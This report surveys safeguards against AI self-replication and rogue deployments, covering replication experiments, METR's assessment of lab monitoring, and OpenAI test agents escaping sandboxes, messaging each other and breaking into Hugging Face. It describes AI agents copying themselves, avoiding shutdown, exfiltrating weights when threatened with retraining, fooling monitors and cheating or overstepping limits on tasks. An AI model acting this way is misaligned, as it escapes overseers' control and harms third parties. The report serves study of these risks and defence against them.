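# Safeguards against autonomous replication and rogue AI deployments: what exists and what has been tested

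## What an AI agent needs in order to run without its developer

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. It might write and run code, read web pages, send messages or place orders. The model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The strongest models of 2026 run on servers that their developers control, so a developer can monitor an agent built on its model, suspend the account behind it, or withdraw the model. The developer would have none of these controls over an agent that ran on stolen or public weights, on computers the agent paid for itself. Someone else would have to stop it, such as the firm renting out the computers, a payment company or a court.

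### Rogue deployment, self-exfiltration, replication and self-sustaining operation

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The term comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, which uses it for a deployment where the safety measures are absent. The two definitions can give different answers. An agent that works under full monitoring on a job no human approved is rogue by METR's definition but arguably not by Redwood's.

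Neither definition requires the agent to leave its developer's computers. If an agent that writes code for an AI company starts extra runs of itself on the company's cluster without any employee asking for them, that is a rogue deployment, even though the weights have not moved and the company can end it as soon as someone notices. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that in early 2026 agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR also assessed how well such a deployment would hold up against security and monitoring.

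Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. If the weights reach outside storage but are never run, the model has exfiltrated itself without creating a rogue deployment. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a rogue deployment inside the company can be substantially worse than self-exfiltration, because the agent may have far more computing power there and can interfere with the company's work.

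An agent replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. This need not involve theft, since an agent built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) can get another copy of the model from a public site. A borderline case is an agent that uses a model hosted by its developer and installs its harness on a second machine, copying everything except the model. If both copies use the same account, suspending that account stops both.

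Self-sustaining operation means running on computers outside the developer's control while obtaining the money, access and repairs needed to continue. A single copy on one rented server would qualify if it paid the monthly bill from its own earnings, while an agent that spread to a hundred machines would not if it lost them all when the first invoices came due. People worry most about a deployment that is both rogue and self-sustaining, meaning that no human has approved it and it does not depend on anyone's goodwill to keep running.

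In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut, a writer on AI risk, responds to the loose use of "rogue AI" in the press by separating breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, and breaking out is an agent getting past its containment. Both have happened, and his main example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. He considers full escape and insider infiltration still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". Full escape seems closest to self-exfiltration followed by self-sustaining operation, and insider infiltration to a rogue deployment within a company. Calling these hypothetical need not contradict METR's conclusion, which was about what agents could plausibly do, not what they had done.

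### Five needs, and who is supposed to deny them

A March paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley lists requirements for a "self-sovereign agent". According to ITWeb's summary, *Self-sovereign AI agents*, such an agent earns revenue, holds the funds in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own compute (computing power) and replicates to persist. ITWeb checked the OpenAI agents of July against the list and found that they had earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute. The list leaves out the model itself, which the agent is assumed to have, and the accounts the agent would have to open. Adding these brings the number of needs to five.

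The agent needs a model to run. If it uses one hosted by the developer, the developer can monitor it and cut off its access. If it tries to steal the weights, it must get past the security protecting them. If the weights are public, nothing prevents it from obtaining them.

An AI agent needs computers to run on. Its harness will run on an ordinary server, but a large model needs specialised chips (GPUs), and few people own enough of them. The relevant safeguards are know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require sellers of computing power to verify their customers' identities, and cloud providers' own detection of abuse.

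An agent needs money, and the safeguard is checks by banks, exchanges and payment firms. According to ITWeb, nobody can switch off a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. If so, the places to intervene are where the agent earns and spends money.

An agent needs accounts with cloud companies, email services, marketplaces and other services, some of which ask for proof of identity. Besides the ordinary checks on people, there are agent identity schemes, which use credentials to tell a website which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Agents have already tried to pass as people. According to Fortune (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles during its tests, and that some of the agents had sustained potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations. This is evidence that an agent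 may try to open accounts under false names. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents can pass identity checks, because creating a profile on a site that asks for no documents doesn't test those checks.

Last, the agent has to survive attempts to stop it. The safeguard against this is shutdown capacity, the technical means and legal authority to stop a model or its copies from running. Companies have started to include shutdown in their definitions. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, "loss of control" covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

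ITWeb describes the remaining gap as "procurement, not research", since anyone can buy each of the Singapore and Berkeley requirements today. This looks right about the components. Payment systems for machines exist (the paper cites ones from Google and Coinbase), and so do agents that earn money from online work. But in ITWeb's account, people with signing authority make the purchases. An agent on its own would have to pass whatever checks the sellers apply, hold all the components at once, and replace any it lost. That is a good deal harder, and how much harder depends on the safeguards.

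### Hosted model, stolen weights, open weights

An agent that calls a hosted model is in principle the easiest to stop, because every step it takes passes through the developer's servers. But the agent may be using someone else's account. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a criminal tool whose instructions the security company Symantec captured with a decoy server. The operators had told the agent to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, using models that strangers were paying for. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them reconnaissance or attempts to use stolen keys. Humans launched this agent, so it was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but it shows that having to pay for a model constrains an agent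 less than it might seem. The tool targeted privately run model servers as well as gateways to commercial accounts, and a developer that can close an account still can't shut down a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine.

Nearly all of a developer's protection against stolen weights has to work before the theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could substitute for scarce experts in building new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Whoever holds stolen weights still has to find GPUs, so after a theft the burden of preventing the model from running passes to the firms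 that rent out chips.

Nobody has to steal a model's weights to run it if the weights are open. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Open-weight models can also be capable. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but outperforms some of them on particular tasks. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, asked policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders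 need models comparable to the attackers'. Even with a prohibition, nobody could recall the models already in circulation.

| Need | Model hosted by its developer | Stolen weights | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Monitoring by the developer; suspension of the account | Security around the weights, up to the theft | No obstacle |
| Computers | Little obstacle: an ordinary server runs the harness | Customer checks and abuse detection at firms renting out GPUs | The same for large models; small ones run on cheaper machines |
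| Money | Payment checks, on model fees and a small server | Payment checks, on GPU rental | Payment checks, on GPU rental or less |
| Accounts | Identity checks at the AI company and elsewhere | Identity checks at cloud and payment firms | Identity checks at cloud and payment firms |
| Survival | The developer can cut off the model | Every host has to act separately | Every host has to act, and fresh copies remain available |

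An agent's harness can often work with a different model, so cutting off access to a hosted model stops the agent permanently only if it has no other model to call.

### From ARC Evals to the developers' safety policies

People worried about AI agents running without their developers before agents could do much of what that requires. In March 2023 ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made public its tests of whether language models, including early versions of GPT-4, could acquire resources, copy themselves to new machines and adapt when something went wrong. It called these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. The team, which soon became METR, also tried to persuade developers to tie their precautions to what their models could do. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, ARC Evals published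 a post on such policies a week later, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from the end of that year, links to the post.

Anthropic and OpenAI both included replication in their safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy set out capability levels and the mitigations each one required, and that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Early signs of self-replication were among the triggers for the third level. OpenAI's framework included model autonomy on its scorecard of tracked risk categories. The most severe level in that category covered a model able to survive and replicate in the wild.

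Replication no longer has that place at either company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a Research Category rather than a Tracked Category, alongside long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI said the Research Categories could pose severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria" for tracking, and that it was developing threat models and evaluations for them. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a coming model might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

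Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It has no threshold for replication. The threshold for misaligned systems is the closest, but it concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. So a model that passed every replication test would not, on that result alone, cross a threshold in Anthropic's policy or enter a tracked category under OpenAI's April 2025 revision. One argument for leaving replication out is that hacking skill and automated research are dangerous in themselves, and a model strong in both could probably replicate as well. But leaving it out gives the companies less reason to measure replication directly.

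### Proposed, in force, in operation, tested

A safeguard is proposed when someone has published a design, a bill or a goal for it. One example is the goal in Anthropic's policy of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for trouble. A safeguard is in force when a law or regulation requires someone to apply it, so a company's voluntary policy doesn't count. It is in operation when someone runs it, as Anthropic does with the classifiers that guard its models against misuse.

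A safeguard counts as tested only if the results were published, because outsiders cannot judge private exercises. It has been tested in an experiment or drill if someone has tried it against an AI agent or rehearsed its use. It has been tested in a real incident if it faced an event that nobody had staged.

These labels are not successive stages. Researchers can test a control that no company runs, and a law can be in force for years before anyone learns whether it would slow an agent down. A safeguard labeled "tested" may have failed its test, and a pass applies only to the models of that time. METR's assessment, for example, covered agents of February and March 2026. Safeguards with a long record against people are the hardest to label. Identity checks have been used against human fraudsters for decades, and that record is useful evidence about forged documents but much weaker evidence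 about an applicant that can approach hundreds of providers in parallel.

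## What replication experiments have shown

Researchers have been asking AI agents to copy themselves since 2023. The early agents failed at almost every stage. By spring 2026, the best model in one test succeeded in four attempts out of five, although on easy targets. Hardly any of the experiments included the obstacles an agent would meet outside a laboratory, such as a payment form, an identity check or a security team. So while the experiments are good evidence of what agents can do, they provide little evidence about whether safeguards would stop them.

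### From separate skills to a whole copy

The first evaluations mostly split replication into smaller tasks and scored each one. Fudan University's project page *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* collects some of the results. Agents that METR built on GPT-4 in 2023 got stuck in loops and made unrealistic plans. Google DeepMind reported in April 2024 that neither of the two Gemini 1.0 models it tested could complete any of its tasks. In February 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3-mini model had not advanced self-exfiltration or resource acquisition enough to count as a medium risk.

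RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, also tested separate skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting a model up on new computers, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. This is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries would pass about half the time if the tries are independent. The Institute also never had an agent carry out the whole sequence in one run. Even so, the Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

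Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) put 32 models into the same harness and gave each system ten trials. They told the agent to replicate itself onto another device, without telling it how. The agent had to sign in to the device, transfer its weights and harness, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded only if the copy was running and answered requests. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded, including one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small enough for a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters.

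This looks odd beside the companies' results, because Fudan's models ranked well below the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested. Pan and colleagues point to their harness, which prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and write down what it still lacked. They note that the companies had published too little about their own harnesses to allow a comparison. Easier access probably also helped. Their definition of replication concerns a device that the agent "has access to", and for ethical reasons they used an imitation of Google Cloud's sign-in on their local network. By Fudan's comparison, METR's earlier test involved signing in to Amazon's cloud, Google DeepMind's involved Google's, and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet. Even signing in to a real service is a much smaller obstacle than opening an account with a company that checks applicants' identities.

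### Copying to keep a service running

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an experiment in which the instructions did not mention copying. The researchers told each agent that it was providing a service from a cluster of computers, that its mission was to keep the service continuously available, and that existing services might be scaled down because resources were short. An automatic process then kept shutting down instances of the agent's service. To complete the task, the agent had to notice this and set up a separate service that the process did not affect.

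Of 21 model variants, 18 responded by launching at least one extra instance in some runs, but only seven ever completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B added instances in 80% of its runs but never escaped the process that was removing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched extra instances in every run and created the most surplus copies overall, but completed the task in only 20% of runs. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per model, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

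The agents in this experiment started with access to the cluster, and its owner could have deleted every copy. Still, an agent that responds to a shutdown by copying itself has the beginnings of a replication ability, even if the same shutdown then removes the copies. But making those copies also uses up resources in a way that an operator could easily see.

### Breaking in first

In 2026 several groups tested agents that had to take over a machine before replicating to it. Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, used a single prompt to tell the agent to break into a named server, obtain login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. The researchers had written the server's application themselves, with one easy weakness and no defensive layers. They counted a run as a success if the copied model answered requests.

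| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
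| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The success rates of 81% and 33% exclude refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability but overstates how often a request would have worked. The Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. An agent built on Opus 4.6 that did this would leave behind copies of a weaker model. Those copies would run without Anthropic, but Anthropic could still cut off the original agent.

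Anthropic's models went from 6% with the May 2025 release to 81% with the February 2026 release, and I don't expect the progress to have stopped.

The newest closed model in the test dates from March 2026. The open-weight models also improved. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a copy, but its same-size successor did so in 13% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tied, but their true rates may differ, because with so few runs either rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

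Air and colleagues then let the copies make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of non-refusing runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. The researchers had rented all four machines and set each copy up to find the next target. They stopped the chain after the third copy. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find its own targets, and the researchers think the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Page quotes an assessment that this kind of attack is "probably less urgent" for now than ransomware or credential theft.

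*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a real outbreak. The Toronto-led team released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed running copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

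The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and the network had no antivirus software, endpoint detection (software that watches a computer for suspicious behaviour) or active firewall. The researchers had also built tools for the copying stage, because the model kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided. With those tools, the worm got a copy running on 88% of the machines it took over. In the main experiment the copies used a shared pool of GPUs, so Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured GPU machine. It succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

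In October 2026, Anthropic reported its own tests, which focused on much cheaper hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another test, GLM-5.2 spread a model across all eight machines of an emulated network in four of five trials, and reached seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so none was both able to replicate and small enough to fit on the devices. A mid-sized model did fit across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or a thousand tokens in about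 43 minutes.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that calling this self-replication was "somewhat of a misnomer". Engadget notes that getting into the emulated machines was trivial. Bailey still expects self-replicating models to arrive, and thinks they will change the economics of attack and defence more than the kinds of attack. Chris Canal, who runs the model-evaluation company EquiStamp, would have put the time to worry seriously at about summer 2027, a little later than Anthropic does.

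### Five steps at 80%

Success rates fall quickly when a task has many steps. If making a copy took five independent steps that each worked 80% of the time, all five would work only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Retries make success much more likely. The chance that at least one of *n* complete attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.67ⁿ, or 55% for two attempts, 70% for three and 86% for five. An agent that can repeat a failed step without starting over does better still. With two tries at each step, it completes each step 96% of the time and the whole sequence 82% of the time.

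All of this assumes that failures are due to chance, but an agent often fails because it cannot do a step at all, in which case it will fail again. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control of the server in nine of Air and colleagues' runs, but did not find the model files it was supposed to copy in any of them. GPT-5.1 produced no copies in 85 attempts. In the five-step example, suppose that one step is impossible on 20% of targets. However often the agent retries, it can succeed on at most 80% of them. If all five steps are like that, and the impossible cases are unrelated, ten attempts on each target give the same 33% success rate as one.

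Correlated failures can also raise the estimate. If the same difficult targets cause the failures at every step, the agent completes all five steps on the other 80% of targets, so a single attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The 33% figure is useful for illustrating how success rates multiply across steps, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

Retries helped the worm spread, but correlated failures slowed it. Guan and colleagues found that individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. Since 88% of the captured machines then received a copy, at most about 39% of attempts could have produced a copy. The worm still reached 62% of the machines, because other copies tried again where earlier attempts had failed. But after a week, 12 or 13 machines typically still had no copy, and the spread had slowed as difficult machines made up more of those remaining.

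In these experiments, failed attempts had no consequences for the agent. Outside them, a failure might set off an alarm or get an account closed. Suppose the agent succeeds in 33% of attempts, and each failure carries a 50% chance that someone notices and stops it permanently. Even with unlimited retries, its chance of ever succeeding is about 50%. If the chance of being caught is 10% per failure, that rises to 83%. A defender can therefore substantially reduce the agent's chance of success without blocking every attempt, but none of these experiments measured how often a defender would notice.

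### Ability and inclination

A model that can replicate when told to may never do so otherwise. Air and colleagues make this distinction and measured only the ability to replicate. Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread, and the Fudan researchers told the AI to replicate in their main experiment. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto work, emphasised in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that although the agent can replicate once launched, "it is launched by a human".

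The Shanghai experiment comes closer to testing whether agents are inclined to replicate, but it is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues told the agents to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service available, and many human administrators would also have started another copy. An earlier version of the experiment is more worrying because threats of shutdown led some models to attempt replication despite a prohibition. Some highly capable models stayed within their limits throughout, so ability alone evidently did not determine which models would copy themselves.

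Fudan's researchers also tested an agent that they had not told to replicate. They gave it an unrelated task during which it could discover that humans intended to shut it down, and they report that it sometimes copied itself elsewhere. In another test, they told the agent to avoid shutdown and it did, which shows only that it was able to.

Air and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. After further training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. This was a controlled evaluation in which the researchers had given the model a reason to exfiltrate its weights. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations. Together, these results suggest that models of that period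 could be pushed into copying themselves but rarely did so unprompted.

Future models may be more inclined to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues argue that developers are training agents to pursue longer-term goals, and that an agent with a long task does better if it survives and controls more resources. The argument is plausible, but it is about what future training will produce, and these experiments only tested existing models. Whether a model would replicate on its own matters much less for deliberate misuse, because a person can supply the goal.

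### The safeguards in the experiments

| Experiment | What researchers asked for | How the agent got machines | Protection in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Replication | Researchers provided a device | Imitation of a cloud sign-in |
| Liu and colleagues | Keeping a service available | It already had access to a cluster | Automatic removal of instances |
| Air and colleagues | Breaking in and replicating | It broke into deliberately vulnerable servers | The models' own refusals |
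| Guan and colleagues | Spreading through a network | It broke into deliberately vulnerable machines | Isolation of the whole network |
| Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware reports | Replication across a network | It entered deliberately exposed emulated devices | None that made entry difficult |

No agent in the table had to pay for a machine or prove its identity to a real company. The experiments did test a few other protections, mostly by accident.

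The models refused inconsistently. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first stage, never at the second, and 78% of the time at the third, although the three tasks were much alike. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 10%. Even a 56% refusal rate does little against someone who can ask repeatedly, and further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether.

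Guan and colleagues' containment worked better, keeping the worm inside in all 15 runs. The worm altered its own code several times after a failure, so the researchers could not rely on restrictions inside the machines it controlled. They put the barriers in the systems that ran the simulated machines and blocked outgoing traffic by default. The result is evidence that isolation works, though the researchers had aimed the worm at the machines in the network, not at the barriers around it. Papernot now recommends that developers keep new models disconnected from the internet during early testing.

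The Shanghai experiment was in effect a crude test of shutdown. Automatic removal of instances defeated 14 of the 21 model variants in every run, even though the agents had permission to start new services, which an operator could revoke. The result is encouraging about weak agents, but we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

Identity checks on people renting compute would not have affected the agents that broke in, because those agents stole the computers they needed. Whoever owns or hosts the machines has to protect against that kind of theft. The checks matter much more for an agent that cannot steal GPUs and has to rent them, but none of the experiments in the table offers evidence on how well they would work.

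The replication in these experiments produced signs that a defender could have noticed. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces while taking about five days to reach half the network. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy and had to transfer about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model. Air and colleagues warn, however, that such transfers are routine on machines used for AI work, and that a worm could spread faster than people respond.

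Guan and colleagues call their worm self-sustaining because it ran its reasoning on captured GPUs, but an agent would need more than that to keep going. The worm did not pay for anything, and it spent a week in a network that nobody was repairing. Its design allows surviving copies to retake cleaned machines, but nobody tried to clean one during the experiment.

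## How quickly AI companies notice agents acting without permission

A defender who blocks few of an agent's attempts can still stop it if someone notices one of them and acts. When an agent runs on its developer's own computers, the one to notice and act is usually the developer, which has logs of the agent's actions and often a written record of its reasoning. In spring 2026 METR examined how well four companies could use these records. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

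### Means, motive and opportunity

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies also supplied the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

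METR found that the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden for long.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks, or to look as if they had. It knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. These findings are much stronger evidence that agents cheat at their work than that they would try to escape as an end in itself. But an agent willing to cheat could still start a rogue deployment if extra copies of itself would help it finish a task.

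Some of the evidence on whether agents have the opportunity to act without permission comes from a drill in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not read the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so an agent could not have kept its planning private as the researcher did. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. That seems right, but only for agents whose reasoning a monitor reads.

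METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. In its view, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A company would begin either response only after it suspected something, so the finding is less reassuring about the period before then. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

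METR openly acknowledges weaknesses in this pilot exercise. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report. METR says its dependence on good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices make it hard to tell which companies had the weak monitors.

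METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second report seems to have appeared by early December.

### The signs OpenAI had

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It had switched off the filters that stop its customers' agents from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released.

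OpenAI's technical report, from late August, gives a dated account that starts months before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to an internal server that supplies software packages, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message there for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees some of the messages and some of the disallowed access |
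| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | The server has failed under the agents' traffic; responders discover the administrator-level compromise and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
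| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
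| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

How slow this was depends on where one starts counting and on what counts as noticing.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 68 days |
| First internet access without permission | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 54 days |
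| Alert of 27 June | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 22 days |
| Security response of 5 July | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 14 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off access | 2 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 8 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI links it to its agents | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI links it to its agents | 4 days |

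*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the delay at a week, presumably counting from the end of the intrusion, and rightly calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. But people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before July. An internal team observed both the messages and the disallowed internet access in late May. The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, only a day after the agents gained administrator control, and the people who investigated it understood that agents were using the server as a message board. They had the main facts two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

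One possible reason is that OpenAI had told these agents to hack. Staff who see an agent probing the network during a hacking test may assume it is part of the test, and a monitor that flagged every sign of hacking would raise alarms constantly. The same behaviour would be far easier to recognise as a problem in an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet.

OpenAI responded more seriously on 5 July, taking the server offline, revoking the agents' credentials and restricting what new runs could do. It told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize there was a message board or why it mattered, even though the on-call staff had known of it for over a week. So OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the evaluations. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet 47 hours later.

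These were new runs, so no agent had survived the clean-up. But OpenAI says the model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access existed. According to Forlini, OpenAI also found that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to look for other agents and for a way to reach the internet. If so, responders could have rebuilt every machine and still seen the same behaviour when someone ran the model again.

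The alert on 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Some of these agents were built on a different internal model, and at first nobody connected this attack to the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, that OpenAI stored in the cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI without being told.

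In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) presented its detection more favourably, writing that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the break-in, stopped it and disclosed it publicly. In August, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

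### How the victim noticed first

Suspicious activity stood out more at Hugging Face because the agents attacked its production systems, where nobody was supposed to be hacking anything. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also uses language models to sort through its security data, and a combination of signals from that system exposed the intrusion. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

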